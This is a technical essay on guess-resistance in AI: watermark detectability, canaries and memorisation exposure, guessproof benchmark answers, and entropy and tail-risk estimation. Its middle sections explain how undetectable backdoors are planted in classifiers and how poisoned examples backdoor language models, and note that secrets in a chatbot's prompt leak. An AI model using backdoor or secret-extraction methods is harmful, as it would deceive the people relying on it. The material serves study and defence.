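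Mazor and colleagues prove that this dependence on vocabulary is unnecessary. Their watermark is undetectable and survives when any fraction of the tokens below one half is replaced at random. It requires only that some fixed fraction of the tokens in a long enough stretch of text carry one bit of entropy each. The proof assumes that learning parity with noise, a standard problem in cryptography, is very hard. The problem is to recover a secret string of bits from equations about it, some of which are wrong.

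One bit is 0.69 nats, so a text that averages only 0.2 nats per token could qualify if about a quarter of its tokens carried a bit each. The theorem doesn't directly give a number of tokens for a real model. Covering random deletions as well as replacements requires either a stronger error-correcting code than anyone has built or an assumption about the pattern of errors that Mazor and colleagues consider unrealistic for most natural language.

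The choice of watermark also affects how predictable a text can be before detection becomes impossible. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, measure a token's uncertainty as one minus the probability of the most likely token. For the basic version of textGrain, no test can detect the watermark in an unedited text of n tokens if this uncertainty shrinks faster than 1/√n as texts get longer. For Aaronson's method, the limit is 1/n. At 10,000 tokens, these limits are on the order of 1% and 0.01%, ignoring constant factors.

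The difference arises because an unlikely token in Aaronson's method usually has a value of R extremely close to 1, so a handful of them can be conclusive. In the basic version of textGrain, each token can provide only limited evidence. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee attribute this limit to how textGrain links tokens to its pseudorandom numbers rather than to its entropy budget, and they construct a toy watermark that uses the same amount of entropy and stays detectable. They also show that a simple sum of scores can't reach the 1/n limit for Aaronson's method, because the noise from ordinary tokens obscures the few conclusive ones.

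### Detection on prose, facts and code

OpenAI's own results show that detection depends on both length and subject. On psychology passages, with a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the textGrain detector found about 95% of marked passages of 400 tokens and about 80% of those of 200 tokens. Detection was clearly lower on mathematics, where there are fewer ways to write the next step.

Sander and colleagues tested their watermark on answers to general questions in five languages, written by OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. The answers averaged about 150 tokens. The detector identified 63% of them as watermarked at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The stricter threshold and shorter texts both make this figure lower than OpenAI's, so we can't tell which watermark is better by comparing the two figures.

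Bahri and Wieting measured how entropy affects watermark detection. They contrast a question with one correct answer, "Where is Mount Whitney?", with a request for a dreamy haiku about a hiking trail. They had two models with 7 billion parameters answer thousands of prompts, then sorted the prompts by the estimated entropy of the responses. For the fifth of prompts with the lowest entropy, detection using the watermark alone classified 75% of the texts correctly. Adding a classifier that had learned to recognise the model's ordinary style raised this to over 95%.

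This test probably favored the watermark. Bahri and Wieting sampled at temperature 1 without cutting off unlikely tokens, and they prevented responses shorter than 250 tokens. A chatbot would normally say where Mount Whitney is in a sentence or two, which gives a detector far less text to analyze.

Anthropic describes the same limits for Claude but gives no detection rates. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is correct, so the watermark can't affect the next word. When a user asks Claude to correct only the grammar of an essay, the watermark can affect only the corrections, and there may be too few of them to make it detectable.

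Code has the same problem, because a program with a wrong name or symbol won't run. Fernandez and colleagues had models rewrite books, Wikipedia articles and short Python programs while adding a watermark. Detection was strong on the books and articles but weak on the programs, which had to keep passing their tests. Smaller models did better than larger ones on code. On prose too, larger models preserved the meaning better but left a weaker mark, because they were more certain of each word. Tsur, Long and colleagues (2025) also single out coding as a hard case in *HeavyWater and SimplexWater*, and look for ways to get the strongest possible signal from nearly fixed choices. A programmer still has some freedom in comments and names, and Anthropic expects most of the watermark in Claude's code to be in places like these.

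### Can whole sentences carry more?

A text of 400 tokens with 0.05 nats of entropy per token has 20 nats in total, or 29 bits. By the counting argument above, 20 bits could be enough for reliable detection with one false alarm in a million, yet the simple score stands out by only about 0.6 standard deviations. The simple score therefore fails to use much of the available entropy.

*Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (Le, Ritter and Goyal, 2026) proposes watermarking predictable text by marking whole sentences. A German sentence may have a dozen good English translations even if most words in each are predictable from the words before. The paper's method, SeqMark, uses the key and the previous sentence to divide possible sentences into accepted and rejected ones, and the model redraws its sentence until it gets an accepted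 one. The detector counts how many sentences are in the accepted group.

A 25-token sentence with 0.1 nats of entropy per token has 2.5 nats in total, equivalent to about 12 equally likely translations. A detector that adds up token scores finds an excess of about 1.6 over unmarked text, with a standard deviation of 5, so the marked sentence stands out by 0.3 standard deviations. If the key instead makes half of all sentences acceptable, at least one of the 12 translations is almost certainly acceptable. A marked sentence then passes nearly every time and an unmarked one half the time, a difference of one standard deviation. The token-level detector would need roughly ten times as many sentences to detect the watermark equally well.

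Le and colleagues explain the advantage differently. They argue that measuring entropy token by token along one output tends to underestimate the entropy of the whole sequence. But an estimate from a single output, like Irregular's from one GPT-5.2 password, can be too high or too low, and the average over many outputs is right. The problem for token-level methods is that the entropy is spread thinly over many tokens, each of which adds noise.

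Earlier methods of marking sentences divided them by meaning. All good translations of a sentence mean nearly the same thing, so these methods tended to accept or reject them together. If the key rejected them all, the model had to give a bad translation or an unmarked one. SeqMark first samples some likely translations and subtracts their average embedding from each one's embedding, which leaves only the differences. This lowers the average similarity between the good translations' embeddings from 0.97 to 0.01, so the key can accept some translations and reject others.

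The table compares SeqMark with the green-list method on single translated sentences and short news summaries. The last column, which isn't in the paper, follows from the reported precision if the test contained equal numbers of marked and human-written texts.

| Task | Method | Marked texts found | Share of flagged texts that were marked | Implied false-alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
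| Translation | Green list | 37% | 57% | 27% |
| Translation | SeqMark | 77% | 77% | 23% |
| Summaries | Green list | 30% | 85% | 5% |
| Summaries | SeqMark | 100% | 81% | 23% |

On translation, SeqMark detected twice as many marked texts with slightly fewer false alarms, which supports the claim that sentences hold usable entropy. The result for summaries is harder to interpret because SeqMark also raised several times as many false alarms. A false-alarm rate of 23% would be far too high for most uses. These outputs contain very few sentences, so longer texts should allow a stricter threshold.

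Anthropic writes that Claude's translations carry a watermark because Claude chooses every word. That is true, but the green-list results suggest that the watermark may be hard to detect in a short translation, where Claude has few good alternatives for each word.

*TTMark* (2026) takes a similar approach on a smaller scale, marking pairs of tokens so that the key can use the combined uncertainty of the next two tokens. In its experiments, this improved detection across several models and existing watermarks, including in low-entropy settings.

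### Are the false-alarm rates right?

A developer can choose almost any false-alarm rate by moving the detector's threshold. At a rate of 1%, the detector would flag about 10,000 of a million essays that people wrote themselves, however long the key is. The threshold calculation assumes that every token in unmarked text has its own independent random number.

Repeated phrases break this assumption. The number R depends only on the key, a few preceding tokens and the token itself, so a phrase gets the same numbers each time it appears. A song that repeats one 20-token line 20 times has 400 tokens but only about 20 different scores, each counted 20 times. The standard deviation of the total is then 20 × √20, or about 89, instead of 20. A threshold meant to give a 1% false-alarm rate would flag such a song about 28% of the time.

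The usual correction is to count each combination of preceding tokens and next token only once. The song then has about 20 scores instead of 400, and the detector needs a threshold suited to 20. This restores the intended false-alarm rate but removes most of the apparent evidence.

Fernandez and colleagues warn that counting each phrase only once per text may not be enough, because people use some phrases far more often than others. If a key happens to give high numbers to common phrases such as "one of the", it will raise the scores of many human texts. The false-alarm rate may therefore be right on average over all keys but wrong for the key a company uses. To address this, they tried 50 keys on unmarked text for each setting, kept the one whose p-values were closest to the expected distribution, and checked the result on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents.

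Sander and colleagues ran a similar check on a million unmarked Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens each. Without entropy weighting, the observed false-alarm rates closely matched the intended ones down to about 1 in 10,000, or about 100 expected false alarms in the whole sample. A million passages are too few to confirm a p-value of 1 in 160 million, which depends on the mathematical model being right far beyond the tested range. Wikipedia passages are also weak evidence about lyrics, legal boilerplate or code, which repeat more often.

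Some detectors report the probability that a text is watermarked instead of a p-value. Google DeepMind's published design for SynthID-Text includes one that learns from examples of marked and unmarked text. Sander and colleagues chose not to use it because it has no guaranteed false-alarm rate, and in their tests it did much worse on kinds of text it hadn't learned from.

The probability that a flagged text is marked also depends on how common marked text is. With 95% detection and a 1% false-alarm rate, it is 99% if half of all texts are marked, but 49% if only one in a hundred is. It would be lower still for text where the watermark is harder to detect, such as mathematics, if the false-alarm rate stayed the same.

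Searching a long document for a marked passage creates more opportunities for false alarms. Sander and colleagues placed 400 marked tokens inside unmarked Wikipedia text and found that scoring the whole document stopped working beyond about 4,000 tokens, because the unmarked text adds noise but no signal. Their detector therefore also scores many shorter sections. A document of 12,000 tokens has roughly 960 of these, and the best of 960 scores will often be high by chance. To correct for this, they multiply the p-value of the best section by the number of sections, and again by three because the detector tries three kinds of search. After these corrections, the p-value for the marked passage was still below 1 in 10,000, although they had sampled the passage at a higher temperature than in their main tests to strengthen the signal.

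## When is the counting argument sound?

The counting argument is sound when a computer draws a secret uniformly from N values, independently of everything the guesser knows. In that case, k guesses succeed with probability at most k/N. The secret key of a watermark is normally a random number of this kind.

Until a guess succeeds, the guesser learns only that each guess was wrong, so the guesser could write down the whole sequence of guesses before making the first one. That list contains at most k different values. Whatever is on the list, the secret is equally likely to be any of the N values, so the chance that the list includes it is at most k/N. A more capable guesser can write a different list, but every list of k different values has the same chance of including the secret.

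A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. At a trillion guesses a second, an attacker makes 3.2 × 10¹⁹ guesses a year and has at most about a one in 10¹⁹ chance of finding the key in that time. If the attacker had started at the Big Bang, the chance of success by now would be about one in 780 million. An attacker who can test each guess against a billion such keys at once, and needs to find only one, has at most a billion times the chance, or about one in 11 billion per year.

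### How each condition can fail

If some values are more likely than others, the limit becomes k × 2⁻ᵐ, where m is the min-entropy, because each guess succeeds with probability at most 2⁻ᵐ. The passwords that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote have about 1.5 bits of min-entropy, so this limit passes 100% at the third guess.

The guesser must also know nothing that depends on the secret. A hint that can take 2ᵇ values multiplies the limit by at most 2ᵇ, since the guesser can prepare one list for each possible hint. But a model can reveal the whole secret. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, added one sentence containing a social security number to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small model on it. When they gave the model the sentence through the first three digits, greedy decoding produced the other six, which someone without the model might need a million tries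 to guess. A secret in the prompt is no safer. If a company writes a random password into a chatbot's instructions and tells it never to reveal the password, a user can still learn it from a single reply that includes it.

If the guesser gets feedback, the proof fails at the step where the guesser writes the list in advance, because each guess can then depend on the replies to earlier ones. This is why forty tries are always enough to open the combination lock whose wheels click.

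Finally, the bound limits only the chance of guessing the secret, but an attacker usually wants what the secret protects and may be able to get it without guessing the secret. If an account has a random 128-bit password but its reset link goes to a mailbox with an easily guessed password, an attacker can get in through the mailbox. A password-locked model has the same weakness, since a few good demonstrations can unlock it without the password.

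### Canaries and exposure

A *canary* is a random string that someone places in data so that, if a model outputs it, this shows that the model trained on the data. The counting argument works well for canaries because the person who plants the string controls how it is drawn.

Carlini and colleagues used sentences such as "The random number is" followed by nine random digits, which allows a billion different canaries. After training, they computed the model's probability for the canary and for every alternative, and ranked them all. They define the canary's *exposure* as

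exposure = log₂ N − log₂ rank

where N is the number of possible canaries. Someone without the model would need an average of 500 million guesses to find the digits. Someone who can query the model's probabilities needs only as many guesses as the canary's rank.

A model that never saw the canary will still assign higher probabilities to some numbers than others, perhaps to 123456789. But its ranking of the numbers doesn't depend on the canary, so the k/N bound applies, and the canary lands in the top k with probability k/N. For such a model, the probability of an exposure of e bits or more is therefore at most 2⁻ᵉ.

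| Canary's rank among a billion | Exposure | Chance of ranking at least this high without training on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 29.9 bits | one in a billion |
| 1,000 | 19.9 bits | one in a million |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 bits | one in a thousand |
| 500,000,000 | 1 bit | one in two |

This calculation requires no assumption about which strings are easy for a model to predict. Judging this is the main difficulty when researchers test ordinary text for memorisation. The calculation compares the drawn string with matched controls, which are all the other strings the developer might have drawn.

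In one experiment, the canary 281265017 was the model's most likely number, about 15 times as probable as the runner-up, which differed from it by one digit. Greedy decoding from the start of the number would have missed it, because the model's most likely first digit was 0.

Carlini and colleagues also tested Smart Compose, a Google feature that completes sentences in emails and learned from millions of users' emails. Canaries that made up about one in a billion training sequences had negligible exposure. A canary that appeared 10,000 times reached an exposure of 10, which means that only about one alternative in a thousand scored as well. It doesn't mean that the canary was 1,000 times as likely as a random alternative, as the paper says, because a rank doesn't give that ratio. The result is good evidence that the model learned something from the canary, though users would still be very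 unlikely to see it by accident. A small translation model fully memorised a canary after only four copies among 100,000 sentence pairs.

Nobody can score every alternative to a long canary, since eight random words from a vocabulary of 267,735 allow about 2¹⁴⁴ combinations. Scoring a random sample gives an estimate, but a sample of a million can't establish an exposure much above 20 bits. Carlini and colleagues therefore fit a smooth curve to the scores and extrapolate. On the nine-digit canaries, a standard statistical test with a million samples detected no mismatch between the curve and the data. But that test is most sensitive to the middle of a distribution, while a very high exposure depends on the extreme tail. An estimate of 144 bits therefore doesn't demonstrate a chance of one in 2¹⁴⁴.

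*Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) still uses exposure to detect slight memorisation of secret codes that a model doesn't write out when prompted, but warns that the values depend on the set of candidates. For example, a code that ranks first among 1,024 candidates has an exposure of 10 bits, and so does one that ranks about 1,000,000th among a billion. These results are equally strong evidence of training, but someone guessing in ranked order would need about a million guesses to find the second code and only one to find the first.

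### The BIG-bench identifier

Benchmark developers use canaries to keep test questions out of training data. BIG-bench, a 2022 collection of language-model tests, has one random string of hexadecimal digits in its files so that AI companies can find and remove any document that contains it. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* reports that other benchmarks then adopted the string, often inside a longer one of their own, and that it also appeared in blog posts about AI evaluation.

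The string is a 32-digit identifier. If the BIG-bench developers generated it in the usual way, it has about 122 random bits, and a model with no exposure to it would have about a one in 10²⁸ chance of producing it in a billion attempts. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, GPT-4, Claude Opus 3, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 have reproduced it. The newest of these date from late 2025, so the list doesn't show whether models from 2026 can do the same. Unless a model had web search or the string was in its prompt, reproducing it shows that the string was in its training data.

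The article also argues that these companies trained on benchmark data. The string alone can't establish this, because a model could have learned it from a blog post that contained no test questions. Google chooses not to filter by canary. In a reply to the article, someone with direct knowledge of Gemini explains that Google instead removes text containing benchmark questions, whether or not the canary is there. Under that policy, a model could reproduce the string without having been trained on the questions. The article describes Anthropic's case as more puzzling, because the company's public statements strongly imply that it does filter by canary.

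As with books, a model's failure to recite the string doesn't show that the developer kept it out of the training data.

### Answers too large to guess

Many mathematics benchmarks mark only the final answer, so a lucky guess counts as a solution. FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems from the research group Epoch AI, is designed to prevent this. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) calls the problems "guessproof". The answers are large numbers or complex mathematical objects, and reviewers check that the chance of guessing one without doing the mathematics is below 1%. A contributor to Tier 4, the hardest level, recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that each answer had to be an exact number with at least about 20 digits.

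A limit of 1% is more useful than the roughly one in 10²⁰ that comes from counting such numbers, because it applies to the best guess of someone who has read the problem. It requires a min-entropy of only 6.6 bits given the question, whereas counting gives about 66. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) relies on counting. For a set of 7,399 training problems, it puts the chance of guessing a small integer answer at 4.76%, or one in 21, and treats the chance for a large integer as zero.

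A large answer can still be easy to find if it follows a pattern. For example, the Catalan numbers, which answer many counting problems, begin 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The fortieth has 22 digits, but anyone who recognises the sequence from five small cases can compute it without proving that the sequence applies to the problem.

Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* describes a model doing much the same on a variant of a public sample problem. Sometimes the model recalled the formula it needed from the literature. When it tried to derive the formula, it succeeded only by calculating small cases and extrapolating. Epoch AI designs the real problems to resist this strategy, but notes that models can be quite good at it.

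Other shortcuts give fully justified answers but skip the work the problem's author intended. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that models solved two problems by the mathematician Jay Pantone using numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended, though both solutions were valid. In Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, a model appeared to have found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that replaced much of the intended work. *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back* quotes a comment from the period of OpenAI's o3 model in which Epoch AI's Elliot Glazer attributed most "solutions" in Tier 3 and many in Tier 2 to heuristic shortcuts. It isn't clear what he counted as a shortcut, and the article's author asked him but got no reply.

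Shortcuts can also lead to a wrong answer. One Tier 4 author thinks that models fail his problem because they make a plausible assumption and don't try to prove it. In *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, Naskręcki examined eleven attempts at a Tier 4 problem whose answer is a large integer. Only one was correct. Three attempts extrapolated from small cases and gave answers between 6.4% and 6.8% too high. Two others answered zero.

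A marking scheme that allowed a 10% error would have accepted those three estimates, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that an answer gets either one point or none. Someone who knows a 20-digit number to within 7% still has more than 10¹⁸ candidates to choose from. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) notes more generally that knowing the rough size of an answer earns no points under exact marking.

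Resistance to guessing matters most when a model gets many attempts. In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on the benchmark 32 times. The share of problems solved at least once rose from 29% after one run to 46% after all 32. Epoch AI discounts lucky guesses because the answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions. The 1% rule alone wouldn't justify discounting them, since 32 guesses with a 1% chance each succeed at least once 28% of the time.

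Epoch AI got better evidence by picking ten problems that no run had solved and trying each one 100 more times. Every attempt failed. If each attempt had a 1% chance of a lucky hit, all thousand would fail only about once in 23,000 times, so the average rate of lucky hits on these problems is probably below 0.3%. The rate could be higher on other problems, because Epoch AI chose ones that every earlier run had failed.

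If a model has already seen the answers, it doesn't matter how large the numbers are. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to many of its problems and solutions, so Epoch AI withholds some from OpenAI. Leaked answers would have led to a higher solve rate on the problems OpenAI could see, but Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of those 28 problems in Tier 4 and 10 of the 20 that OpenAI couldn't see.

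Mistakes in the answer key are a more ordinary problem. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. When answers are large, such errors are more likely to understate a model's ability than to overstate it, because a model is very unlikely to match a wrong 20-digit number unless it makes the same mistake as the problem's author.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls guessproof answers only a partial defence, because nobody checks the reasoning. This weakness is obvious when answers are small. Deep Think gave the correct answer to an olympiad problem, a surprising 3, in four of ten attempts, each time with completely wrong reasoning. A correct 20-digit answer is strong evidence that the model found a method that works for that problem, but the model may not be able to prove the method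 correct.

### Security that rests on hard computation

An attacker who holds a file encrypted with a 128-bit key knows something that depends on the key, so the k/N bound doesn't apply. With unlimited computing power, the attacker could try every key, and unless the file is very short, usually only one would give readable text. The file is safe because nobody knows a practical way to find that key. We assume that no such way exists, but this is an assumption about *computational hardness* that counting the keys can't prove. Even treating the key as uniformly random usually requires an assumption of this kind, because the key comes from a cryptographic random generator.

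Computational hardness can also protect a backdoor from detection. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse any decision by altering the application very slightly. The paper gives two main ways, with different guarantees, to build such a backdoor so that nobody without the key can feasibly detect it.

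The signature backdoor works for any classifier. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The company adds a check to the model that treats one part of each input as a message and another as its signature, and overrides the model's decision if the signature is valid. The bank can't feasibly find a single input on which this model differs from the original, even if it reads the weights, although it might notice the check itself. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. It needs an assumption beyond the number of possible signatures because the model contains everything needed to check a guess, so an attacker with unlimited time would eventually find a valid one.

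The random-feature backdoor stays hidden even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a network with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed during training. The company follows the agreed training procedure but draws those weights from a doctored source, which hides a periodic pattern along one secret direction. Adding the secret vector to an input flips the sign of every feature, which reverses the network's decision.

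Telling the doctored numbers from genuine ones would be as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The proof assumes that no efficient method solves the hardest cases of these problems. A variant for another type of network relies on the difficulty of finding a hidden group of points in a random graph, where every point in the group is connected to every other.

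This backdoor is easy to copy once someone has used it. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key. The signature backdoor doesn't have this weakness, because old signatures don't help anyone forge new ones.

The proofs cover only detectors that run in polynomial time, which means their running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The proofs also concern classifiers, and the random-feature result covers networks far simpler than a language model. In larger networks, training normally changes the random starting weights. Goldwasser and colleagues call the random-feature result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. They do show how to make the signature backdoor survive it.

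Most published backdoors for language models come from poisoned training examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that these backdoors can't have the same protection if the secret rule enters training only through the examples' labels. Training on such examples teaches the model which inputs are triggers, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and get a model that recognises triggers about as well. If the rule is too hard for any efficient defender to learn, the attacker can't train a model to follow it either, and the backdoor doesn't work.

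Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker could plant the backdoor and the defender could reconstruct its rule. When reconstructing the rule meant solving a hard cryptographic problem, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

The theorem assumes that the defender already has representative examples of triggers, which an attacker can make very hard to find. It also doesn't cover an attacker who tampers with the random numbers used in training or writes the secret directly into the weights.

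## How should a claim of guess-resistance be measured and stated?

The k/N bound needs a secret that a known process drew uniformly, and few claims about language models meet that condition. Most rest on a count of possible strings or on a small test. You can check such a claim in six steps:

1. Name the target and the process that produced it.
2. List what the guesser knows.
3. Choose the measure that fits the threat.
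4. Estimate it, and give the error of the estimate.
5. Multiply by the number of tries and users.
6. Look for ways to reach the same goal without guessing.

### The target and the guesser

The target of a guess may be one exact string, such as a password, or any string that has a certain effect. If a backdoor also responds to inexact versions of its trigger, there are many targets, and the chance that a random draw matches one of them is the sum of their probabilities.

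The process that produces the output includes the model version, the prompt, the temperature and any program that handles the output. No single estimate of guess-resistance applies to all "passwords from Claude Code", because the wording of the request affected whether the agent called a secure generator.

A claim of guess-resistance should be based on the assumption that the guesser knows everything about the process except the random draws, unless there is a good reason to do otherwise. If protection depends on keeping the process secret, one leak removes that protection for every user, whereas a fresh random draw has to be guessed separately for each user. A claim that depends on the guesser not knowing the process should include that assumption.

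### Which measure fits which threat?

| Threat or purpose | Measure | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An attacker gets a few tries | Min-entropy, or the sum of the k largest probabilities | Only the most common outputs matter |
| An attacker gets a great many tries | Guess rank | It counts the strings the attacker would try first |
| A model might produce a certain string by accident across many runs | Generation probability | The model draws the strings, and nobody works through a list |
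| A developer wants to know how strong a watermark can be, or how varied outputs are on average | Shannon entropy | Both depend on the average amount of choice |

NIST uses min-entropy in its standards for random number generation. It treats a string as having "full entropy" if each bit carries at least 1 − 2⁻³² bits of min-entropy.

A string's generation probability alone doesn't give its guess rank, which is its position in the guesser's list. The two are easy to confuse because less likely strings always come later in the list. In *Monte Carlo Strength Evaluation*, Dell'Amico and Filippone point out that a password with probability 2⁻¹⁵ could be the first guess under one model and the thousandth under another. For strings of equal rank, the models they tested gave probabilities that differed by orders of magnitude.

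### Estimating min-entropy from samples

The simplest estimate uses the share of the most common output. Sönmez Turan, Barker and colleagues, in *Recommendation for the Entropy Sources Used for Random Bit Generation*, the NIST standard known as SP 800-90B, add a margin for sampling error. If the most common value makes up a share p̂ of n samples, they calculate

p_upper = p̂ + 2.576 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1))

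and report −log₂ p_upper as the min-entropy. The factor 2.576 gives the upper end of a 99% confidence interval. For the Claude Opus 4.6 passwords, where the favourite appeared 18 times in 50, p̂ is 0.36 and p_upper is 0.54, so the estimate is 0.9 bits.

The formula is unreliable when the most common value has appeared only once or twice. Irregular's 50 passwords from Gemini 3 Flash contained no repeats, so p̂ is 2% and p_upper is 7.2%. An exact calculation gives a higher limit of 9.1%, even at the lower confidence level of 95%, because a password with that probability would appear at most once in 50 samples only 5% of the time. A limit of 9.1% guarantees only 3.5 bits. For larger samples of n passwords with no repeats, the limit is about 4.7/n.

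The standard calls for a million samples, which greatly improves the approximation, but even a million different strings would give an estimate of only 18 bits. The standard is meant for physical noise sources, which produce long streams of small symbols such as bits or bytes. Successive symbols may depend on one another, so the standard specifies ten estimators, several of which test for such patterns, and uses the lowest result. Applying only the most-common-value formula to the separate characters of a password would repeat Irregular's mistake of treating them as independent.

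Counting repeats, or collisions, uses the sample differently. Fifty samples form 1,225 pairs, and the share of pairs that match estimates Σpᵢ², the chance that two independent draws agree. In the Claude sample, 156 pairs match, or 12.7%. The largest probability must lie between Σpᵢ² and its square root, which here means between 12.7% and 36%, or 1.5 to 3.0 bits of min-entropy. (These figures ignore sampling error. The standard's own collision estimate uses the average wait until a value repeats.)

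Directly counting the most common output is more precise in this case, but collisions can expose a weak source even when no output is more likely than the others. If a source picks uniformly from 2²⁰ strings, about 1,200 samples have a 50% chance of containing a repeat, although each string has a probability of only about one in a million.

Samples can show that a source is weak, but not that it has 128 bits of min-entropy, because nobody could collect enough of them. Evidence for that much min-entropy has to come from how the output is generated, for instance from program code that calls a cryptographic random generator.

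### Scoring a known string

An evaluator who knows the string and can see the model's token probabilities can compute the string's generation probability q in one pass over the text, without sampling, as Hayes and colleagues showed for memorised passages. The string then takes 1/q samples to appear, on average. Hayes and colleagues deliberately set no general threshold for acceptable risk. They suggest comparing the number of samples needed with an attacker's budget, which a provider can limit by restricting how many requests each user makes.

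The score is exact only for the settings that produced it. If one token of the string ranks 41st at its position, a service that samples from the top 40 will never write the string, although the unrestricted model might. A model may also be able to produce the same text through different token sequences, and the usual calculation covers only one of them.

A more serious problem is that a model can reveal the same secret in many different sentences, so the probability of any one sentence is only a lower limit on the probability of a leak. The evaluator therefore has to sample answers and judge their content, which takes far more work than calculating the probability of one sentence.

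### Estimating guess rank

Finding a string's guess rank requires counting the strings with a higher probability, and listing them is impractical when there are trillions. Researchers once ran a cluster of 64 computers for several days to simulate about 2⁴⁵ guesses. In 2015 Dell'Amico and Filippone instead estimated the count from a random sample of strings drawn from the guesser's model.

The number of strings more likely than the target can be estimated from n strings drawn from the model. Each draw that is more likely than the target adds 1/(n × p) to the estimate, where p is that string's probability. A string with probability p is drawn n × p times on average, so it contributes 1 on average. The expected total is therefore exactly the true number.

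Suppose a model writes one password with probability 40%, four others with 10% each, and 1,900 more with 0.01% each. A huge number of even rarer passwords make up the remaining 1%. In a sample of ten, the 40% password appears four times, the 10% passwords appear four times in total, and two of the 0.01% passwords appear once each.

- For a target with probability 0.01%, only the first eight draws count. The estimate is 4/(10 × 0.4) + 4/(10 × 0.1) = 1 + 4 = 5, which happens to be exactly right.
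- For a target among the rarest passwords, all ten draws count. The two extra ones add 1/(10 × 0.0001), or 1,000, each, so the estimate is 2,005. The true number is 1,905.

The second estimate was lucky. About 11% of samples of ten contain no password with a probability below 10%, and the estimate from those samples is at most 10. With 10,000 draws, the standard deviation of the estimate falls to about 39, or 2% of the true number.

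Real password models behave the same way. Dell'Amico and Filippone found that 100 to 1,000 samples gave estimates of the right order of magnitude, and 100,000 gave a relative error of around 1%. The estimates became unreliable for extremely unlikely passwords, because they depended on whether one or two very rare strings happened to be in the sample. Stanek's *Revisiting Monte Carlo Strength Evaluation* (2024) reports only slightly better precision from improved sampling. *Confident Monte Carlo*, by Liu, Blocki and Bai, rigorously analyses the errors for guessing curves, which show what share of passwords an attacker would crack with a given number of guesses.

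The method needs only a way to sample strings and a probability for each, so it should also work for passwords from a language model whose token probabilities are available. An evaluator would have to use the same prompt and temperature as the process being tested.

### Small samples and the wrong model

A sample of 50 will usually miss any particular output with a probability well below 2%, even if such outputs together make up half of the total probability. Missing varied outputs makes a naive estimate of entropy too low, as Yang and colleagues warn. For a password, that error is on the cautious side. But if the rare outputs are dangerous instructions or leaked secrets, missing them makes the model look safer than it is.

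Using the wrong model for the guesser tends to make a secret look too strong. Suppose outputs come from a distribution p, and an evaluator scores them with a model q. The average surprise is

−Σ pᵢ log₂ qᵢ = H(p) + D(p‖q)

where H(p) is the true Shannon entropy and D, the relative entropy, is never negative. If a source returns one of two strings with equal probability, and the evaluator's model gives each a probability of one in 1,024, the evaluator measures 10 bits instead of 1. The rating of around 100 bits that KeePass gave a Claude password is a real case of this error.

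The equation applies to averages, so a poor model can still rank an individual string too early. Dell'Amico and Filippone compared several ways of guessing passwords and found that the best one depended on the number of guesses. A method based on templates, such as three letters followed by three digits, worked best at first but never guessed roughly a third of the passwords. Those passwords would look impossible to guess if tested with that method alone, but other methods found most of them. They suggest testing a password against several methods and reporting the lowest strength.

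### What does a clean test prove?

Suppose a tester runs a model n times and never sees the unwanted output. If its true rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that the test leaves open at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996.

| Runs without the event | Highest rate still plausible | Events in a million further runs at that rate |
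| --- | --- | --- |
| 128 | 2.3% | 23,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | one in a million | 1 |

For 99% confidence, replace 3 with 4.6. If the test does turn up one event, the 95% limit is about 4.7/n.

The rule assumes independent runs under the conditions that the claim covers. With greedy decoding, a thousand repeats of one prompt count as a single observation. Testing a thousand different prompts, chosen at random from real use, gives a limit on the average rate over such prompts but not on the rate for the worst one. If the detector recognises only half of the bad outputs, a test that finds none supports a limit of 6/n.

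Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* how much a short test can miss. They gave five safety-trained open models 313 harmful requests, without trying to trick them. Under greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

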